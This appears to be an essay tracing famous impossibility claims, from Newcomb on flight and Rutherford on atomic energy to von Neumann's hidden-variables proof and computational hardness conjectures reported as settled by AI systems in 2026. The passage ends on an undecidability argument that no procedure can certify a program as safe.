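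Newcomb had some recent evidence for his claim, since Langley's full-sized machine had fallen into the Potomac two weeks before his essay of October 1903. He also pointed to the long history of failure, and argued that people almost never solve a problem that their predecessors failed to solve unless they discover something new. But light petrol engines had existed for less than twenty years, so most earlier attempts had almost no chance of success and their failure was weak evidence. The Wrights used spruce, cotton cloth, wire and a 12-horsepower engine. These were all known to science in 1903, so Newcomb's claim was false as he had stated it.

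### Rutherford and Fermi on atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Reports of his wording differ. Today in Science History quotes him as calling the energy "a very poor kind of thing". The report in *The Times*, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), includes his reasoning that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton that caused it had supplied, but that the process would lose energy on average. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among the physicists who agreed with him.

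Rutherford was talking about an experiment that his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had carried out in 1932. They fired protons at lithium, and each nucleus that split released around 70 times the energy of the proton that hit it. But only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus, so they put in more than ten million times as much energy as they got out. Rutherford was right about proton beams, and nobody has since built a power station that works this way.

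The wider claim, about any transformation of atoms, failed because of the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. In *Atomic Transmutation*, the report of the meeting in *Nature*, A. F. (1933) recorded the warning about moonshine but also predicted that the neutron would be a powerful research tool. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and within weeks thought of a chain reaction, in which the experimenter supplies only the first neutron. If the nucleus it hits releases two neutrons, those can split two more nuclei, then four, and after 80 doublings about half a kilogram of uranium has split.

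The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford saw this possibility too and played it down to postpone a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous wrong prediction did not reflect what he believed. The point seems hard to settle now.

Szilard spent years looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction. On 21 December 1938, after disappointing experiments with indium, he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finding that neutrons split uranium.

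In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that early in 1939 he wanted American physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions, and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Enrico Fermi, then the leading expert on neutrons. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. He said ten per cent when asked what "remote" meant. Rabi replied that a ten per cent chance was not remote if the outcome could kill them.

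Fermi had thought about the idea and had raised it himself at a private meeting in Washington. His estimate of 10% was also not a claim of impossibility, and a single event cannot refute it. But it was probably too low for the first step, the release of neutrons. Szilard saw at once that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have more neutrons than nuclei of their size normally hold, and so would have to shed some. He and Walter Zinn confirmed this by experiment on 3 March 1939, and Fermi's own experiment also found the neutrons.

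A harder problem was whether enough neutrons would survive to keep a reaction going. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson believed that uranium in water would sustain a reaction until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. That July Szilard calculated that graphite looked promising. Fermi led the team that started the first reactor, built of uranium and graphite, in December 1942.

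### Which mistakes were reasonable?

In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked for examples of scientists who wrongly thought something impossible or extremely hard but whose error nobody could have foreseen. An example qualified if the case for possibility would have been the weaker one in a careful debate using the knowledge of the time. He did not count claims like Newcomb's about flight, which he described as scientists "just completely making up their pessimism". This is a little unfair to Newcomb, who did offer arguments, but most of the evidence against them was already in print.

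Yudkowsky was more forgiving of Fermi. All the routes to a nuclear weapon may depend on uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and decays over hundreds of millions of years. If physicists had appeared a few billion years later, almost none would have been left. On this view, nuclear weapons were very nearly impossible, so a low estimate might have been fair. Yudkowsky still couldn't see why the figure should be 10% and not 2% or 50%. This defence of Fermi's estimate also relies on facts nobody knew when he gave it.

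His main test case was the age of the Sun. In the nineteenth century the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how long the Sun could have been shining. If it were made of coal it would burn out in about 5,000 years. The best source of energy that physicists knew was gravity, since a shrinking ball of gas heats up. The energy available is roughly GM²/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R its radius. Dividing by the rate at which the Sun gives off energy, L, gives

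GM²/(RL) ≈ 30 million years.

Kelvin's estimates of the Sun's age ranged from about 20 million to 100 million years or more, and Yudkowsky cites one of about 60 million. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old, and nuclear fusion has kept it shining that long. One commenter doubted that underestimating an age counts as pessimism, and another replied that Kelvin's figures implied the Earth would soon freeze.

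Kelvin comes closer to passing the test than the others. No physicist of the 1860s could have named a better source of energy, and he explicitly left room for sources still unknown. But he was still too confident. Geologists thought that the rocks had taken hundreds of millions of years to form, which was independent evidence that his calculation was missing a source of heat.

Rutherford does fairly well by the same standard. Szilard thought of the chain reaction using only what physicists knew in 1933, so others could have had the idea. But he then searched for five years without finding an element that would sustain one, which suggests the case for atomic power was weak at the time.

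A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Theorists had argued that such a flat crystal would be unstable, yet in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one. The argument was correct, but it assumed a sheet of practically unlimited size with nothing to hold it flat. People had overlooked those assumptions, and a real sheet can sit on a backing.

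### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. It may say, for example, that a particle has a 50% chance of giving either of two results, and nothing about which one will occur. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule this out. It runs roughly as follows:

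1. Suppose hidden variables exist. Then one could in principle sort particles into groups within which every quantity has a single definite value.
2. In any group, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages: average(A + B) = average(A) + average(B).
3. From this and some milder conditions, it follows that the averages in every group obey the standard quantum formula.
4. Under that formula, every group has some quantity whose results vary. So the groups in step 1 cannot exist.

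Steps 3 and 4 are sound mathematics. The trouble is in step 2, and the spin of an electron shows why. Physicists can measure spin along a vertical axis, a quantity written σz, or along a horizontal one, σx. In suitable units each measurement gives +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity σz + σx, whose square is

(σz + σx)² = σz² + σx² + (σzσx + σxσz) = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The bracket is zero because swapping the order of these two quantities changes the sign of their product. The sum can therefore only be +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. But if a particle had a definite value of +1 or −1 for each of the two spins, the values would add up to −2, 0 or +2.

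The apparent paradox goes away once we consider how the sum is measured. An experimenter can't measure it by adding a result for σz to a result for σx, because the two measurements need magnets pointing in different directions and the first disturbs the second. Instead, the experimenter turns the magnet to 45 degrees, halfway between the axes, and multiplies the result by √2. This is a third experiment, and its result for a single particle need not equal the sum of what the other two would have given.

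The averages do add up. In a beam of particles whose vertical spin is always +1, the average of σz is 1 and the average of σx is 0. Measurements of σz + σx give +√2 about 85% of the time and −√2 about 15% of the time, so their average is also 1. Von Neumann applied this rule, which holds for every group that quantum mechanics describes, to groups with no variation. In such a group the average is the value of each particle, and the rule has to fail.

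Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, raised this objection in 1935, but hardly anyone took notice. She argued that adding averages is obviously legitimate only when the two quantities can be measured together. For other quantities it is a special feature of quantum mechanics, and von Neumann could not assume that it would still hold for particles sorted by properties that quantum mechanics leaves out.

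In 1952 David Bohm published a theory of the kind that von Neumann's proof had supposedly ruled out. It developed an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in the 1920s. In Bohm's theory, every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. The theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. A spin result depends on the particle's starting position and on how the experimenter sets up the magnet, so the values for different set-ups don't have to add up. Many physicists went on citing von Neumann's proof after Bohm's theory appeared.

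John Bell finally explained the conflict in a 1966 paper. He showed that von Neumann's proof and several later ones required hidden variables to do more than reproduce the measured results. *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (Laudisa, 2013) quotes Bell's verdict that these extra requirements are "quite unreasonable" because a result depends on the measuring instrument as well as on the particle.

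Bell also proved a stronger theorem about a narrower class of theories, those in which a result cannot depend on what somebody far away chooses to measure. A later version of it is easy to follow. Alice measures either A or A′ on one particle, and Bob measures either B or B′ on its distant partner. Each result is +1 or −1. If all four values exist in advance, then

A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

must equal +2 or −2, because one of the brackets is always zero and the other is +2 or −2. The average over many pairs therefore lies between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages as large as 2√2, about 2.83, for some directions of measurement, and many experiments have confirmed this. Bohm's theory escapes because a choice made in one place can affect a result in another. So hidden variables are possible, but local ones are not (unless they are somehow correlated with the experimenters' choices,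 which few physicists believe).

The philosopher of physics Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misread von Neumann, and Dennis Dieks later took a similar view. On Bub's reading, von Neumann knew that the sum of two incompatible quantities has meaning only through averages. He was proving that nobody can add hidden variables while keeping the way quantum mechanics represents physical quantities. That is true, and Bohm's theory does abandon that representation. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that von Neumann had overlooked something. Whatever he meant, most physicists took from his book the general claim that hidden variables are impossible, which is false.

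### What a no-go theorem shows

Physicists often call impossibility theorems no-go theorems, and philosophers disagree about how much they show. Laudisa complains of an "industry" that turns out negative results about quantum mechanics. He criticizes a theorem meant to show that even non-local theories cannot be "realistic". He argues that it defines realism so strictly that earlier results had already ruled it out, and that physicists should first settle what the world contains according to their theory. Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, supports this method but defends another theorem Laudisa attacks, about whether theories like Bohm's can be reconciled with relativity. So people who agree on how to examine a theorem may still disagree about whether its assumptions are acceptable.

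How much a theorem rules out can also depend on what one wants to do. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, discusses a result about three particles for which quantum mechanics and any local theory make opposite predictions with certainty. Many physicists consider it more powerful than Bell's theorem, since in principle a single experiment could decide the matter. The result is a strong argument against local theories of nature, but an engineer who only wants a machine that produces the same results can still build one from ordinary parts, provided that one part is allowed to send another a single bit.

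Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, go further and treat no-go theorems as guides to construction. They quote Radin Dardashti's description of them as "methodological tools in theory development", and compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination of assumptions doesn't work, which leaves the others to try.

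Freeborn and colleagues use the example of Haag's theorem, from the 1950s, which concerns a standard method for predicting what happens when particles collide. The method treats the particles as moving freely and adds their interaction separately. The theorem implies that this cannot work under the usual assumptions, because the particles would never interact. Yet physicists use the method constantly, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiment. They simplify their calculations in ways that break a symmetry the theorem assumes. Other physicists have replaced the method with a more careful one that avoids the contradiction. Freeborn and colleagues think the theorem was valuable because it showed which assumption to change. They don't extend this view to Bell's theorem, whose assumptions are much harder to give up.

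Finding a loophole in an impossibility theorem does not guarantee success. A 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula seemed to forbid certain symmetries between particles. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, notes that a loophole in it led to a huge literature on supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a partner. Experimenters have still found none of these partners, so the theory may not describe nature.

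Hossenfelder concludes that nobody can ever be certain that something is physically impossible, because no proof is more reliable than its assumptions and no observation can prove those assumptions true. She is right about certainty, but her argument applies equally to perpetual motion and to a slightly better battery, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to work on.

### Claims that stood

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposed perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube using only a straightedge and compass. Nobody had yet proved any of the three constructions impossible, and physicists had not yet formulated the conservation of energy, but all four tasks are now known to be impossible.

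Squaring the circle means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle. For a circle of radius 1, the square's side must be √π. Straightedge and compass can only produce lengths obtained from whole numbers by arithmetic and repeated square roots, and every such length solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation, which rules out √π as well. The theorems do not rule out approximations or other tools. A draughtsman can still use 355/113 for π, which is wrong by less than one part in ten million, and anyone who may put two marks on the straightedge can trisect an angle.

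Newcomb suggested that flight might turn out to be impossible, like squaring the circle. He was wrong about that, but in the same essay he also dismissed a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known substance could withstand the pressure. Nobody has yet flown one. In 1901 he also defended the scientists whom the public had ridiculed for doubting that dynamite would bring rain to Texas. Popular collections of wrong predictions quote Newcomb on aeroplanes but omit these other two judgements.

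Such collections can't show how often experts are wrong, because they include only the errors. Experts' correct claims that something is impossible rarely become famous. A list of ten mistakes would look the same whether experts had made 1,000 claims of impossibility, for an error rate of 1%, or only twenty, for an error rate of 50%.

The lists have other faults. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one contributor cited Mortimer Taube's 1960 statement that machines cannot play chess. Another checked the source and found that Taube meant machines could not experience the game as a person does, and had not denied that they could choose good moves. The example was then marked as apparently wrong. Rutherford's remark is usually quoted without its reference to the means available at the time. Some hardness conjectures in computing were refuted in 2026, and such a list could easily include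 them without counting those that have not been.

There is also an opposite bias, because people mostly remember the engineering problems that somebody solved. This makes "they said it couldn't be done" sound like better evidence than it is. Newcomb rightly warned in 1901 that having seen many wonders is no reason to think nothing is impossible. Measuring how often such claims are wrong would require a list compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, with every claim followed up. The Academy's list meets that condition, but it has only four entries, all of which its members had good reason to think hopeless.

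### Audit records

| Case | Exact claim | Support | Dedicated effort | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb on flight, 1901–1906 | No combination of known materials, machines and forces can carry people long distances through the air | A scaling law that ignored speed, worries about landing, past failures | A few dozen serious experimenters, most of them without a light engine | False since the Wrights' flights of 1903 to 1905 |
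| Rutherford on atomic energy, 1933 | Transforming atoms will not yield useful power with present means and knowledge | Measured energy losses with proton beams | A handful of laboratories, none trying to produce power | True of proton beams. False in general since 1942 |
| Fermi on a chain reaction, 1939 | About a 10% chance that uranium emits neutrons and sustains a chain reaction | Expert judgement, before anyone had measured the neutrons | Szilard's search from 1933 and the first weeks of work on fission | The reaction works. One outcome cannot refute a probability |
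| Kelvin on the Sun, from 1862 | The Sun has shone for at most some tens or hundreds of millions of years, unless it has an unknown source of heat | A correct calculation from the energy sources then known | Several decades of work by a few physicists, with geologists objecting | False by a factor of roughly 50 to 200, because of nuclear fusion |
| Von Neumann on hidden variables, 1932 | As most readers took it: no hidden variables can underlie quantum mechanics | A valid theorem with an unreasonable assumption about sums | Very few people before the 1960s, partly because of the proof | False in general since 1952. Bell's theorem rules out local hidden variables |
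| Squaring the circle | Nobody can do it exactly with straightedge and compass | At first long failure, then Lindemann's theorem of 1882 | More than 2,000 years of attempts | Stands. Very good approximations exist |
| Perpetual motion | No machine can do work for ever without a supply of energy | At first long failure, then the conservation of energy | Centuries of attempts by inventors | Stands |

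## Hardness claims in computer science, and what happened to them in 2026

Many impossibility claims that computer scientists rely on are conditional results, which are proofs that hold only if an unproved conjecture is true. A typical one states that no program can solve a certain problem quickly if some better-known problem is hard. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of these conjectures, showing some to be false and others true.

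### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of on-off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "A on, or B off, or D on", and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Engineers can translate many problems in chip design and scheduling into this form.

Checking whether a proposed setting works is easy, but finding one that works may be hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. A polynomial-time program for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such program exists, which would mean P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

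Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that needs only about 1.618^n, or 8 × 10^20 for 100 switches. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* puts the record in August 2026 at about 1.307^n, or 4 × 10^11 for 100 switches.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this progress has a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Exhaustive search corresponds to c = 1, the 1985 method to 0.69 and the 2026 record to 0.39. Under the hypothesis, researchers could reduce this number further, but not below some fixed value above zero. A stronger version, SETH, adds that as the rules get longer, the running time of the best possible method approaches that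 of exhaustive search.

### Why people believed it

Around 2024, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing P ≠ NP and ETH. He published them on the blog in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had tried and failed to solve problems like 3-SAT quickly, and a fast solution to one of them would give a fast solution to every problem in NP, which he found hard to believe. He had only the first reason for believing ETH, plus his own opinion.

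In 2011 Timon Hertli brought the base of the running time down to about 1.30704, and fifteen years later it was still about 1.30703. The results from this period all refined a single method, so by the argument about independent attempts they were much weaker evidence that the base was close to its lowest possible value than their number suggests.

Far more people also used the hypothesis than tried to refute it. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of published results assume ETH, but assuming a conjecture doesn't test it. There were some doubters, including Ryan Williams of MIT, who had said for years that he didn't believe SETH. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, a prediction that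 held for ten years.

### How one hard problem makes others hard

The results that depend on ETH use reductions, which translate one problem into another. In 3-colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A program can translate any 3-SAT puzzle into a network that has such a colouring exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for 3-colouring would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT, so if 3-SAT is hard, 3-colouring is too.

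The lower bound ETH gives for a problem depends on how much the original puzzle grows when it is translated into that problem. Let s be the number of switches plus the number of rules in the puzzle. Translating it into a colouring problem produces a network whose number of points, n, is proportional to s, so under ETH no method can colour the network in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) means a quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. Translating it into the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines produces about s² points. A method that found the trip in 2^o(√n) steps would solve the original puzzle in 2^o(s) steps, so ETH rules out methods that fast, but this translation does not rule out slower ones.

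### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, which is roughly a hundred long books. Both algorithms take about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. SETH implies ETH, so it is false as well.

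*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) outlines how the algorithm works. The algorithm counts the variable assignments that satisfy every clause, which also shows whether any exist.

1. Write the count as a sum over all settings, in which a setting contributes 1 if it obeys every rule and 0 otherwise.
2. Encode this sum in K tables of numbers, arranged so that every pair of tables shares a string of bits on which the two must agree.
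3. Replace the agreement conditions with an exact sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. The order of calculation affects the cost, just as ab + ac takes two multiplications and a(b + c) takes one. Splitting the sum lets the program use a different order for each term.
4. Within each term, merge groups of tables and apply the same procedure to the result.

Each extra level of step 4 squares the number of tables and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. After j levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^j and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(2^j). The saving is therefore proportional to √(log K), which produces the √(log n) in the running time. The log log n comes from an earlier step that reduces puzzles with many rules to puzzles with few.

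The saving grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, log log n / √(log n) is 0.66 for 2^100 switches and 0.13 for 2^10,000. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin estimates that the proved bound beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT only above 2^(2.2 × 10^12) switches, and his improvements lower that threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). OpenAI's algorithm is no more usable, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and rules.

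Practical programs for such puzzles work quite differently and often solve cases with hundreds of thousands of switches, because engineers' puzzles are rarely the worst case. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat these programs. ETH is false, but it may well be true that nobody can solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles of a few thousand switches, which is a more practical claim.

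The result is secure. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Williams to lead the outside review, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. Simpler proofs appeared within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof by the end of November.

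That short proof suggests that people could have refuted ETH much earlier, and that their failure to do so was weaker evidence for ETH than it seemed. But a proof is much easier to find once people know the statement is true, and Mazor and Pass also used ChatGPT extensively.

### What lost its support and what still stands

A result derived from a false assumption can still be true, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) have not all fared the same.

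Some hardness claims are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms carry over to a large family of problems, including Independent Set, which asks for a large group of points with no links between them. These problems can now be solved in 2^o(n) time.

The proofs of other hardness claims no longer hold, but the claims may still be true. If the chosen points must form a connected network, the natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n switches, and the factor of log n more than cancels the saving. The best method for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities) still takes roughly 2^n steps.

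A WIRED headline declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant". Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) reply in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that researchers can save most of the ETH results by weakening them slightly. They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are much slower than that. The table shows what each assumption rules out, where n is the number of points.

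| Problem | Under ETH (false) | Under SH (open) | If P ≠ NP (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network with three colours | 2^o(n) steps | 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps | Polynomial time |
| Round trip through a network without crossings | 2^o(√n) steps | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps | Polynomial time |
| Shortest tour of points on a plane | 2^o(√n) steps | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps | Polynomial time |

The repair works, but the evidence for SH is the same kind that ETH had, namely that nobody has refuted it. Majdoddin did prove that one class of algorithms resembling Anthropic's can never violate SH, but this excludes only one family of methods, which is the situation Lipton warned about. Brunner and colleagues already discuss still weaker hypotheses in case SH fails too.

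The last column is unaffected. Results that assume only P ≠ NP, including some on the difficulty of explaining neural networks, stand as they did before October. Proofs of undecidability don't depend on any of these conjectures. Fortnow says faster algorithms of this kind for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, which is far beyond the new results, and P = NP would require an even faster algorithm.

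### Three other conjectures

ETH was one of four favourite conjectures that Gasarch reviewed on 1 November. Two of the others had also been disproved, both by Anthropic. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers believed that any method would need about n² steps for a list of n numbers, but the new one takes n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring overhead. The other concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where a new method lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Gasarch suggests new conjectures with exponents of 1.5 and 2.5, though he allows that an AI might beat 1.5 too.

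OpenAI's model proved the fourth conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture. Many limits on how closely fast methods can approximate the best answer depended on it. For example, a simple method finds a set of points that touches every link in a network and is at most twice as large as necessary. With the conjecture proved, no fast method can guarantee a factor noticeably below two unless P = NP. The proof came in the same few weeks that AI weakened another body of impossibility results.

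### Matrix multiplication

The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, about 2.81. Decades of further work reduced it to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many experts expected somebody to reach 2 eventually.

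*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an October proof by OpenAI that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in n^(2.25+ε) steps for any ε > 0. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4. For matrices 10,000 wide, ignoring constant factors, the old exponent gives about 3 × 10^9 steps, 9/4 gives 10^9, and the hoped-for exponent of 2 would give 10^8.

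The optimists were wrong, although a much better method than anyone had found did exist. They had seen the exponent fall for decades and expected it to reach its obvious limit of 2. Believers in ETH made a similar mistake when they saw progress on 3-SAT nearly stop and expected it to go no further. Some published results held only if the exponent was 2, and those have lost their support too.

### Program obfuscation

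Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can learn its secrets from the code. Boaz Barak and six colleagues, including Impagliazzo, studied the strongest version of obfuscation in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). This version requires that anyone holding the obfuscated code can learn no more than someone who can only run the program on inputs and see its outputs.

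They proved that no method achieves this for every program. The main idea is to construct two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply. The first outputs the reply if given the password, and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if it gets the secret reply. Someone with the code of both can feed the first to the second and get a 1. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly never guess the password, so they can't tell the first program from one that always outputs zero. The code therefore reveals something that the inputs and outputs don't, however well it is scrambled.

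This is a worst-case claim, since the proof relies on programs built for the purpose. The same paper also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of equal size do exactly the same thing, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers later showed that they could build a wide range of tools from it, even though it sounds nearly useless. The first candidate appeared in 2013, and attacks broke several versions of it. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one whose security rests on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years, though it is far too slow for practical use.

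The construction is a conditional result, and the events of 2026 don't seem to have undermined its assumptions yet. Anthropic's November attack on lattice cryptography requires a quantum computer and applies to certain structured lattices, while a later version of the construction doesn't use lattice assumptions. A large quantum computer would break that version anyway, by a method known since the 1990s. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't save enough steps to contradict the assumptions. But The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. If those discoveries concern elliptic curves, which are widely used, the construction may be at risk because it relies on them too.

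### What human effort measures now

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, examines the 100 open problems that mathematicians discussed most. Researchers and AI systems resolved 32 of them in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Decades of failure by mathematicians were therefore weaker evidence that a problem was out of reach than most people had presumed before 2026.

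Gasarch describes his own surprise in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch 2026). In May he had suggested that a striking result from OpenAI might be a rare event. On 1 September he said he would write about AI and mathematics once an AI had solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, and agreed that this might take a while. OpenAI announced such a solution a week later.

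This means that p in the first section's Bayes calculation, the chance that an attempt would have found an existing solution, was probably low for much human work on these problems. Person-years are also no longer an adequate measure of effort, because a few days of computing may now count for more than a decade of a small field's work. A record of dedicated effort should therefore include what AI systems have tried, how often and with what instructions.

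An AI's failure to solve a problem in a single attempt is weak evidence that the problem has no solution. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372. If every problem had a provable answer, a single attempt had about a 9% chance of success on average. At that rate, one failure would raise the probability that a problem has no solution from 50% to only about 52%. The chance of success also varies widely between problems.

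One reason not to expect the same success in AI safety is that a mathematical proof can be checked automatically. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a company can run thousands of attempts, keep the few that work, and use the same signal to train better models. Even in mathematics, human understanding lags behind, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

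Many AI safety problems lack such a check. A model can propose a statement of human values or a test for deception, but no program can confirm that the statement is right or that the test would work on a more capable system. A wrong answer may also look convincing to the people judging it. AI should help most where researchers can turn part of a safety problem into a theorem or a measurable task, and its work elsewhere will be much harder to evaluate.

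### Audit records

| Case | Exact claim | Support | Dedicated effort | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 1999 | Every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some c > 0 | Failure to find anything faster. No theorem | Decades of work on faster algorithms, much of it refining one method, and few known attempts at refutation | False since October 2026. The new algorithms are useless in practice, and the weaker SH is open |
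| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT | Long failure, and the sweeping consequences if it were false | More than fifty years of human work, and some recent work by AI | Open, and widely believed |
| Matrix multiplication | As many experts hoped: the exponent is 2. As now proved: no method gets below 9/4 | For the hope, a long run of improvements. For the limit, a theorem | More than fifty years of work by a small field, then AI | The hope was false. The limit of 9/4 stands |
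| Program obfuscation, 2001 | No method hides everything except inputs and outputs for every program | A theorem, proved with specially built programs | About twenty years of work on the weaker goal | Stands. A construction of the weaker form exists if its assumptions hold, and no published result of 2026 seems to break them |

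## Proofs that no procedure can certify an AI as safe

Since 2021, several papers have used proofs of undecidability to argue that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every input. The AI results of 2026 did not affect such proofs.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose there is a perfect safety checker. It reads the code of any program, always finishes, and correctly answers "harmful" or "harmless". The following steps show that no such checker can exist.

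1. Write a new program, Contrary, that contains a copy of the checker.
2. Have Contrary produce its own code, which is a standard programming trick, and give that code to the checker.
3. If the checker answers "harmless", Contrary wipes a hospital's records.
4. If the checker answers "harmful", Contrary prints "hello" and stops.

The checker is wrong either way, however clever it is, and Contrary needs only a few lines besides the copy. In 1936 Turing used essentially this argument for his result on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will stop.

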